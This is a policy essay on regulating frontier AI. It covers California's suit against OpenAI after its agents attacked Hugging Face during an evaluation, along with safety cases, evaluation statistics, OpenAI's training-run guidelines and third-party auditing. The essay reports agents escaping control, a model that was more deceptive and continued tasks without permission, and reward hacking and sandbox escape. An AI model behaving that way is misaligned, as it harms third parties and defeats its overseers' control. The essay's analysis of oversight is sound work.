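California instead sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. By early October, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and does not mention a claim under SB 53.

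Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that its public promises about safety were deceptive. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

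OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company also pointed to its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned agents. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

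The lawsuit raises the question of whether safeguards are adequate, which SB 53 leaves out. At his press conference, Bonta summed up the law as a very general principle, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A court that accepted this argument would be judging OpenAI's safeguards by their effects on other people, regardless of what was in its framework. Following its own framework therefore may not protect a developer with an unfamiliar method.

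The fines would probably be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, they would owe $400,000 in total, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of another statute, possibly SB 53, could still become part of the case.

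### Should the law require adequacy?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thinks legislators should settle what counts as an adequate framework. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard existed to prevent this.

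The claim is right about state frontier AI laws but too broad if it includes Europe, where providers have a legal duty to mitigate systemic risks. But Europe has no fixed standard of acceptable risk written by anyone other than the companies.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a US federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework and review them regularly. Reviewers would carry out "compliance assurance", checking that a developer follows its framework, and "adequacy assurance", checking that the framework meets the federal minimum. Private bodies could eventually help with compliance assurance, but the government would never delegate adequacy assurance, because those judgements shape the next set of standards.

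The plan would leave some room for new methods. ARI accepts that advances in safety research might justify relaxing a technical requirement, as long as safety margins did not fall. If a developer demonstrated stronger measures, the regulator could also raise the minimum for everyone. But every framework would have to include capability tests and express its thresholds in terms of model behaviour or evaluation results. If reviewers disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved. Unfamiliar safeguards would be more likely to be disputed, so the plan could discourage developers from proposing them, even though it is meant to reward improvements.

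*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, defends the flexible approach of California's SB 53. It argues that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and by giving government bodies power to verify the companies' claims. The evidence can then inform stricter laws.

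According to the report, the level of detail in frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years. A detailed framework gives the Attorney General something definite to enforce, and more precise wording might have prevented the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. But detail also commits the developer to particular tests and safeguards, which is awkward if the method is new and still changing. A developer could reduce that problem by firmly stating what result it will achieve and what would count as failure, while updating the technical details as it learns more.

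Ziosi and her co-authors do not present SB 53 as sufficient, and write that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. One of them has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

Events in 2026 support that concern. A watchdog group made the complaints about OpenAI's frameworks after reading public documents, and the state used a subpoena to investigate the company's incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said it still did not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. Trusting companies to choose their methods makes sense while nobody can write a good standard,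 but California's means of verification look weak. Developers with better methods also lose out, because SB 53 gives no official the task of deciding whether an unusual safeguard is good enough, so a strong safety argument can have the same standing as a poor one.

When an aircraft has a novel feature that existing standards do not adequately cover, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can write special conditions, which are additional requirements for that design. When a design does not literally meet an existing rule, the manufacturer can ask for a finding of an equivalent level of safety by showing that other features make up for the difference. Special conditions can prove inadequate. The FAA wrote them for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 in 2007, but had to ground the aircraft in 2013 after batteries overheated. AI regulators cannot yet use similar procedures because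 they have no detailed safety standard for ordinary models with which to compare another method. The AI Office and the states also do not approve models before release, so a developer has no application in which to request such a finding. Even if they could approve models, they would need enough engineers to write conditions for a system that perhaps only its developer understands.

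## Safety cases: an argument in place of a test score

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Test results are usually part of the evidence, so a developer that writes a safety case still has to evaluate its model, but it also has to explain why the results justify what it wants to do next. A company that promises to hold back any model scoring above 90% on a virology test has not explained why a model scoring 85% would be safe, which a safety case would have to do.

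### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the claim that the developer wants to prove, and the scope is the context in which the proof holds. The claim must be about an outcome, such as the model's risk being below a given level, and not just that the developer tested the model with the best available methods.

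They sketch a case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, which anyone with a free online account can use. The sketch illustrates the format, and they do not say that it would be good enough for a real model. A reviewer could attack each part of it:

| Part | In the sketch | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year | Who chose this level of risk? Why ignore an event that kills 900? |
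| Argument | The model is too weak to cause such an event even if it tries, because it stays below a set of capability limits | Do the limits cover every route to the harm? Could several weaker abilities combine to cause it? |
| Evidence | Evaluation results, reports from outside testers, expert advice on the limits, and forecasts of later improvements | Did the testers draw out the model's full ability? Could someone else repeat the results? |
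| Context | Public access, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff | Does the real release match this description? What change would make the case out of date? |

In the sketch, the answer to the last question is an expiry condition. The developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model passes those margins, the developer must write a new case.

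In a safety case, the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. If a company runs only a few tests and finds nothing dangerous, a framework based on thresholds may let it proceed because the model has not crossed one. Under a safety case, the same limited evidence would count against release.

A safety framework covers all of a company's advanced models, while a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues would let a developer start from its framework, for instance by arguing that a model stays below the framework's thresholds. But the developer would then have to defend those thresholds. It would therefore have to address adequacy in its own paperwork, a question American state laws mostly leave out.

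### From nuclear plants to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that something was safe by following design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail. Safety cases make the company responsible for that analysis.

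Britain wrote the method into law for offshore energy installations in 1992. The method also spread to defence and aerospace, and engineers developed ways to diagram the arguments. The most widely used, Goal Structuring Notation, puts the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the supporting data at the bottom. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation. Carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted safety cases.

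Interest in safety cases for advanced AI grew quickly in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. Its researchers wrote templates and sketches that developers could adapt. One uses an inability argument, in which the developer argues that its model cannot carry out a dangerous cyberattack. Another covers AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a model so closely that it could not do serious harm even if it tried.

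Developers will need the second kind of argument more as models improve. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for hacking, so it could hardly argue that Astra lacks the ability. It would have to show that its safeguards are good enough or that Astra would not use the ability to cause a catastrophe. Both claims are harder to test than whether a model can complete a task.

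Feakins and colleagues find a structural fault in the institute's cyber template. One claim, that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", is followed directly by the evidence, without the argument a safety engineer would expect to explain why the evidence proves the claim. Without that argument, a reviewer cannot tell whether the developer has considered, say, an attacker who uses the model for only one step of an attack.

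### What 60 failures can prove

Suppose a company gives a model 60 independent attempts at a dangerous task, with its safeguards switched off, and the model fails every time. If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

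A model that succeeded more than about 5% of the time would have been unlikely to fail all 60 attempts. But a success rate of 4.9% would still be consistent with the results, and at that rate another 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Running more tests lowers the upper bound only slowly. To bring it down to one in ten million, the company would need about 30 million failures in a row.

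The company also has to show that the attempts drew out the model's full ability, because the bound applies only to the model as the company tested it, with particular prompts, tools and time limits. Evidence could include attempts by specialists, further training on similar tasks and checks for deliberate underperformance. A reviewer should read some transcripts, because if a broken tool caused every failure, the attempts were not independent and the company has learned almost nothing about the model.

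The task must also resemble the real harm. A model's failure is reassuring if the test is easier than a real attack, but a model that fails a harder test might still be able to carry out a real attack. A model that cannot complete an attack alone might also help a person through the one step they find difficult, so the company should also test people working with the model.

Next, the company needs evidence about its safeguards. Suppose skilled testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help past the model's filter, and the filter stops them all. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 1% on the chance that an attempt gets through. Multiplying the two bounds gives a combined upper bound of roughly 0.05%, or one success in every 2,000 malicious attempts.

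This multiplication is valid only if the 4.9% bound also holds for the attempts that get past the filter. It may not, because people who are good at evading filters may also be good at using the model. Each bound also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be only 90% confident that both are right.

Finally, the number of uses has to be limited. The table shows the chance of at least one success at the highest rates these tests do not rule out. The true rates could be far lower.

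| Malicious attempts | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 38% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

A company could use these figures to argue for releasing the model to a small group of vetted customers, with monitoring that would cut off an attacker well before the hundredth attempt. The same figures would not support a public release, which might attract thousands of malicious attempts. Even for the small group, a 5% chance of success would be far too high if success meant many deaths. The company would then need further evidence, for example that an attacker would still lack essential materials or that the authorities could stop the attack in time.

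The original evaluation is now one piece of evidence among several, but the argument still depends on it. Without the 60 attempts, the company would have no estimate of the model's ability and would have to rely on the filter alone. Most of the additional evidence also comes from tests, including tests of the filter and of people using the model. A developer that offers a safety case to avoid evaluation may therefore end up doing more evaluation.

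### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. These guidelines call for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards the desired results. This makes agents more capable, but it can also teach them to cheat.

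The first part of the guidelines covers technical safeguards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. People and AI agents would look for such flaws in the training data, and graders would penalise models that exploit them. OpenAI would track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking a run. Graders would not see a model's written reasoning, because a model pressured to make its reasoning look good might learn to hide what it is doing.

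Other safeguards would limit the damage if a model misbehaves anyway. Testers would use saved versions of models from frontier runs to look for ways out of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which a model trains. The company would store records of agents' actions where nobody could later edit them. Monitors would send urgent alerts to an on-call employee, and the run would pause automatically if nobody responded in time.

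卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains how a run would be approved under the operational guidelines. A second member of staff would write a dissent, looking for holes in the safety documentation and giving an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to respond. The documentation would then go to a group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the argument was valid. If someone found a new problem that undermined it, such as a security flaw, the company would activate a plan to pause every affected run.

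The last part covers investigations after a model misbehaves. Researchers would look for the cause in the training process, for example by removing one element of it and checking whether the behaviour still appeared. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings once the investigation ended.

OpenAI admits that it cannot yet fully meet the standard that the term "safety case" implies. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigor of those for aircraft or nuclear plants is difficult because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. It is still working on a framework to codify the practices. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow them fully and still have no case for releasing the model.

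In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on lists of known risks, because a very capable model might cause harm in a way nobody had listed. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right for a safety case, because an attempt is evidence about the model's intentions whether or not it succeeds.

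Buhl and colleagues' distinction between a safety case and a checklist applies here too. A company could complete every step OpenAI recommends and still need to say how much risk it accepts and why those steps keep the risk below that level. The dissent and the vetoes may be the most useful part, because they give particular people the job of finding fault with the argument and the power to act on what they find.

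By 18 November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training and runs frontier training without live internet access.

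OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that it held back for safety reasons. It based that decision on ordinary evaluation results, even though it had begun to write safety cases. According to a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had done, and it sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission.

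### How close the EU's Model Report comes

The EU's Code of Practice requires a Model Report that is similar to a safety case, though the Code does not call it one. The report contains a claim that the risks are acceptable, with reasons, evidence and conditions.

| | Safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it | OpenAI's training guidelines | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Any major decision, such as whether to release a model | Whether to start or continue a reinforcement-learning run | Whether to release a model |
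| Who reviews it | Ideally an independent third party, before the decision | A dissenting colleague and senior leaders with vetoes | The AI Office, possibly after release |
| Place of testing | One kind of evidence; the developer chooses the methods | Tests of alignment, containment and monitoring | State-of-the-art evaluations, which the Code requires |

The Code is stricter about evidence, but a signatory could still write its justification as a full safety case. That justification is probably the best place in European law for a developer to present one.

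OpenAI's documents for training runs may not reach regulators by this route. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework states that the company's processes for complying with European and Californian law apply to released models, and to internal use in some cases where a model might evade oversight. A safety case for continuing a training run would often come too early to be covered. The AI Office could request it, but only if the office knew it existed.

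### Rigour in name only

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that much of the AI research uses the name "safety case" without enough of the method's substance. Researchers justify safety cases for AI by citing the method's record in nuclear power and aviation, but that record is not a reason to trust a safety case that leaves out the techniques those industries use.

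Feakins and colleagues' main example is timing. Aircraft engineers can argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and flight tests help confirm this. In much of the AI research, the developer looks for dangerous behaviour in a finished model and argues that the model is safe because it found none. Feakins and colleagues would start the safety case before training and update it until the developer retires the model. The case would record choices such as which dangerous material to remove from the training data.

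Without this continuing work, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that exists only to approve a decision somebody has already made. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this objection because they apply during training. But Feakins and colleagues also criticise proposals to write separate cases for separate stages, because choices made at one stage affect the risks at another, and this criticism applies to a case that covers only reinforcement learning.

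Numbers can also give a false impression of precision. No test of a reasonable size could establish the one-in-ten-million limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, so a developer would have to make assumptions about attackers, safeguards and the steps between a model's answer and a disaster. Standards help with such choices in many industries. Carmakers, for example, have ISO 26262, an international standard that sets safety levels for different hazards, but frontier AI developers have no equivalent.

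British safety law relies on the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this would help with a puzzle about extreme risks, which is that the expected harm looks infinite if a model has even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation. The principle may not solve the puzzle, because if the harm is unlimited, no cost of preventing it could be disproportionate. In practice someone would have to put a finite value on the harm, and Feakins and colleagues ask who should decide which harms count.

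Safety cases have long been in use, but Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that they work, partly because severe accidents are too rare for a good comparison. Practitioners mostly consider them effective. This is a reason to try them alongside existing evaluations, but only a weak reason to accept them as a replacement.

### When developers make their own case

The developer has an interest in concluding that its product is safe, and a reviewer who begins with a persuasive document may look for reasons to agree. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They accept that his criticism is fair when companies make safety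 cases badly.

The developer also knows its system best, so an outsider would struggle to write the first draft. An explicit argument at least lets critics see which claims to challenge. Readers of a system card full of scores have to guess which ones the company relied on, whereas a safety case should show what would follow if a particular result were wrong.

Some researchers have proposed that a critic write an opposing "risk case" explaining why the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea, and that the idea's inventors meant it to replace safety cases. Even so, OpenAI's dissent serves a similar purpose with fewer resources. Its weakness is that the writer is a colleague, who could find it awkward to criticise a run that the company badly wants to continue.

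Outsiders have started to look at some of this material. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce will receive safety case documentation as it reviews the company's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

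Apollo's assessment has the structure of a safety case. It will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company:

- training did not reward such behaviour;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- models have not tried it during internal use; and
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims support one another. If the last one failed, for example, the company would have less reason to trust its records of internal use, because a model might have misbehaved without anyone noticing. A list of separate test scores would make that connection easy to miss.

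OpenAI still controls much of what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. A reviewer with such limits can check the evidence in a safety case but may never find what the developer left out. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

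### Who could review a case, and who requires one

Even a reviewer with full access may not have enough time or expertise. Greenblatt and two other outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A full safety case would cover everything that might plausibly go wrong, rather than a single incident.

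A regulator would face the same problem with less specialised staff. The AI Office could begin by asking for a safety case on one narrow claim, such as whether a sandbox would contain a particular model, and hire outside experts to look for flaws in the argument. The UK AI Security Institute probably has more relevant experience than any regulator, but it can only advise.

None of the frontier AI laws in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a full safety case. The voluntary practices that US agencies published in October 2026, as The Vanguard USA describes them, do not prescribe one either. There appears to be no public record of an authority reviewing a full safety case for a frontier model, though the AI Office may have read similar arguments in confidential Model Reports.

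OpenAI has since proposed a rule that would come closer to requiring a safety case. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want companies to prove, each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold, that their safeguards are adequate. At the first threshold, companies would mainly have to show that they can still monitor the model.

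Evaluation results would determine when a company had to make its argument. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity (how well a model predicts the next part of a text) and other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play.

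## Assessing the company: developer-level rules and independent verifiers

Model-level evaluation can measure an agent's hacking skill, but the attack on Hugging Face also depended on how well OpenAI had isolated its test. Two proposals, developer-level regulation and independent verifiers, would focus more on the company.

### Which companies a law would cover

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers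 could choose a different amount, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a test of the company's models.

By one count, only five to ten American firms develop frontier AI. A high spending threshold would spare startups and let a government with few technical experts concentrate on those firms. Legislators can also follow company budgets more easily than changes in how engineers train models. Because the threshold includes planned spending, a new and well-funded company could have duties before it finished its first large model.

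### Why model thresholds age badly

California's failed bill S.B. 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such thresholds go out of date quickly, and their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. o1 reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more computing power for that reasoning, which a training-compute threshold doesn't count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding.

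Training compute is also becoming harder to define. If a developer used one model to write training data for another, for example, a law would have to specify whether the compute used to produce that data counts toward the second model's total. If two states defined this differently, the same model could be covered in only one of them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models will probably exceed any threshold lawmakers set today. But as computing gets cheaper, many less remarkable models will exceed it too, and officials would then spend time on them. A regulator could keep raising the threshold, but it would still be a poor guide to danger if companies kept finding other ways to improve their models.

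A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. They argue that a company could then avoid regulation by not looking for such abilities. Governments depend on developers for much of what they know about these risks, so they shouldn't reward a company for staying ignorant.

### What a regulator would examine

Some of the risks in the paper have little to do with any model's test scores. A foreign government might steal a secret method for building powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check.

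Other risks come from combining models. Suppose a company's best agent can work alone for long periods but lacks non-public data about making biological weapons, while a much weaker model at the same company has some of that data. Separate tests might find each model safe enough, but someone with access to both could use them together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. They can approve drugs individually because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI service is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on the developer continuing to monitor it and defend it against new attacks.

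The paper leaves the duties open, partly because its two authors may disagree about them. The lightest rules would require only disclosure. Stricter ones might make companies appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire safety auditors before especially risky decisions. The strictest would have AI companies inspected continuously, as nuclear plants are now.

If a law aimed at models requires a company to report each new release, lawmakers must decide how much an update must change a model before it counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the systems it was training, storing or deploying, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also disclose major decisions likely to increase capability or risk substantially. Under such a rule, it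 would not matter whether OpenAI regarded the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a new model.

### Small firms, shared budgets and good paperwork

A small firm might build a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this objection. If only a few such firms existed, lawmakers could write separate company-level rules for them. If dangerous models became common, governments might restrict who could possess them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt this would work without close international cooperation and worry about its effect on personal liberty. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They also think the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose risks that others did not.

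Models with dangerous hacking skills may soon be common, because the open-weight models in UK AISI's comparison were only four to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, anyone could download a model with similar skills by about April 2027. Some developers of such models might spend less than $1 billion, and many of the models' users certainly would.

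Companies might also divide their spending among several legal entities so that none reaches the threshold. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, for example in labour law and banking supervision, and there are so few firms at the frontier that evasion would be easy to spot. Honest accounting could be harder, because someone has to decide how much of the cost to count when a company's research improves both its search engine and its frontier model. The paper doesn't deal with this case, but it would matter mainly to companies near the threshold.

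Inspectors could also find a company well organised without learning whether its models are safe. A developer might have a respected chief risk officer and careful records, and still release a model that helps a novice make a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not answer this objection directly, but they say that rules for companies would still have to deal with models, and their disclosure rule would require a developer to report what tests it had run. This kind of regulation would therefore give little help to a developer that wanted to stop testing its models. The developer could offer more kinds of evidence, such as good security and governance, but a regulator would still want to know what its models could do.

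### How much is already law

California and Illinois have adopted part of the idea. Both apply their strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and also consider the computing power used to train a company's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a law could sensibly begin with a model threshold if its duties covered the company's wider activities. California's SB 53 does much of this, since its duties cover governance, security and a developer's internal use of its models.

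The match is incomplete. California still requires a transparency report for each new model, so companies and officials must decide what counts as new. California's revenue test also covers different companies from a spending test. A laboratory that had spent $1.5 billion of investors' money on training but had not yet sold anything would meet the $1 billion spending test, yet California would not require it to publish a framework. Such a company might also try an unfamiliar design.

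The EU's AI Act bases its obligations on the model, but providers that sign the Code of Practice also agree to assign responsibility for risk within the company. None of these laws provides for routine government inspections of developers. California and Illinois are turning to private auditors instead.

### Regulatory markets

The case for private verifiers comes largely from a theory called regulatory markets, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied to AI. A government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they would achieve it. Each AI company must hire one. The regulators choose their own methods and compete for clients. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

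Licensing private regulators could suit a developer with a new safety method. The government would not have to decide whether capability tests were better than, say, a proof about a system's design. A private regulator could accept the proof if it was confident that the company would still achieve the required outcome. The regulator would lose its licence if it kept making bad decisions.

But the government can judge results only if it can observe them, and catastrophes are rare. Suppose the clients of a lenient regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a strict one have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the lenient regulator would have about a 95% chance of a clean record, compared with 99.5% for the strict one. The government would probably see no difference between them, although one allowed ten times the risk. It would need other evidence, such as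 near misses or its own checks on a sample of the regulators' work, and gathering that evidence would require some of the expertise the government had hoped to get from the market.

### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

The AI provisions of California's SB 813 were close to this theory at first, but later versions moved some way from it. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was once a fellow, sponsored the bill. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that it originally concerned how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced its text with a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", private bodies that would certify AI models and applications.

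The Attorney General would have recognised each body for three years at a time. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for ensuring that the models it certified posed acceptable levels of risk, including from cyberattacks, weapons, malign persuasion and models acting autonomously. A recognised body could also have withdrawn a model's certificate.

A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified at the time. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as "civil immunity". By May, McNerney had weakened this protection to a rebuttable presumption, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the person suing could have tried to prove otherwise.

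McNerney removed the presumption when he rewrote the bill again. Under the January 2026 version, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a new state commission would have recognised the verifiers. The legislature later dropped the commission too.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would recognise verifiers | What a developer would gain in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A defence against liability if the model was certified |
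| May 2025 | Attorney General | A presumption of reasonable care, which the other side could rebut |
| January 2026 | A new commission on AI standards and safety | No special protection |
| July 2026, with committee amendments | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | An audit would be relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

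The original protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. Removing it weakened both incentives. It also means that a person harmed by an AI system can still argue that an audited company was careless.

### How a verifier gains recognition

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for independent verification organisations and say what applicants must submit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls SB 813 the first such AI safety law in the country and says it takes effect on 1 January.

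An applicant will have to submit evidence of its competence and of how it meets the agency's criteria. It must also describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and provide any documents the agency needs to check its claims. When writing the criteria, the agency must consider at least how an applicant assesses the risks of systems in operation, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from control by the companies it assesses.

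Once recognised, the organisation can assess a system for any developer that chooses to hire it. Every year it must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its standards and methods, and of any relevant changes to its governance or funding. The summary does not have to include its findings about any particular company.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending recognition. In these procedures, it must take into account failures to follow appropriate standards, misleading statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and any other conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence.

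AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, covers a wider group of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that from 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may check whether the controls around an AI system meet state law. To register, an auditor must describe the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. Anyone will be able to report misconduct through the agency's website. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the Attorney General.

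An auditor removed from the register could no longer legally carry out these audits, whereas one that lost only its recognition under SB 813 could probably continue as an ordinary registered auditor.

### What a developer gains

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. Earlier versions offered certification and legal protection to developers that cooperated, but the enacted law offers neither. If someone sues a developer over harm from its system, a court can consider that the developer had an audit that met a standard identified under the law. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make the developer liable.

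A favorable audit report might also reassure customers, insurers or investors. But if an auditor found a serious problem and the developer ignored it, the developer would look worse in court than if it had never known. Some developers may therefore prefer not to request an audit.

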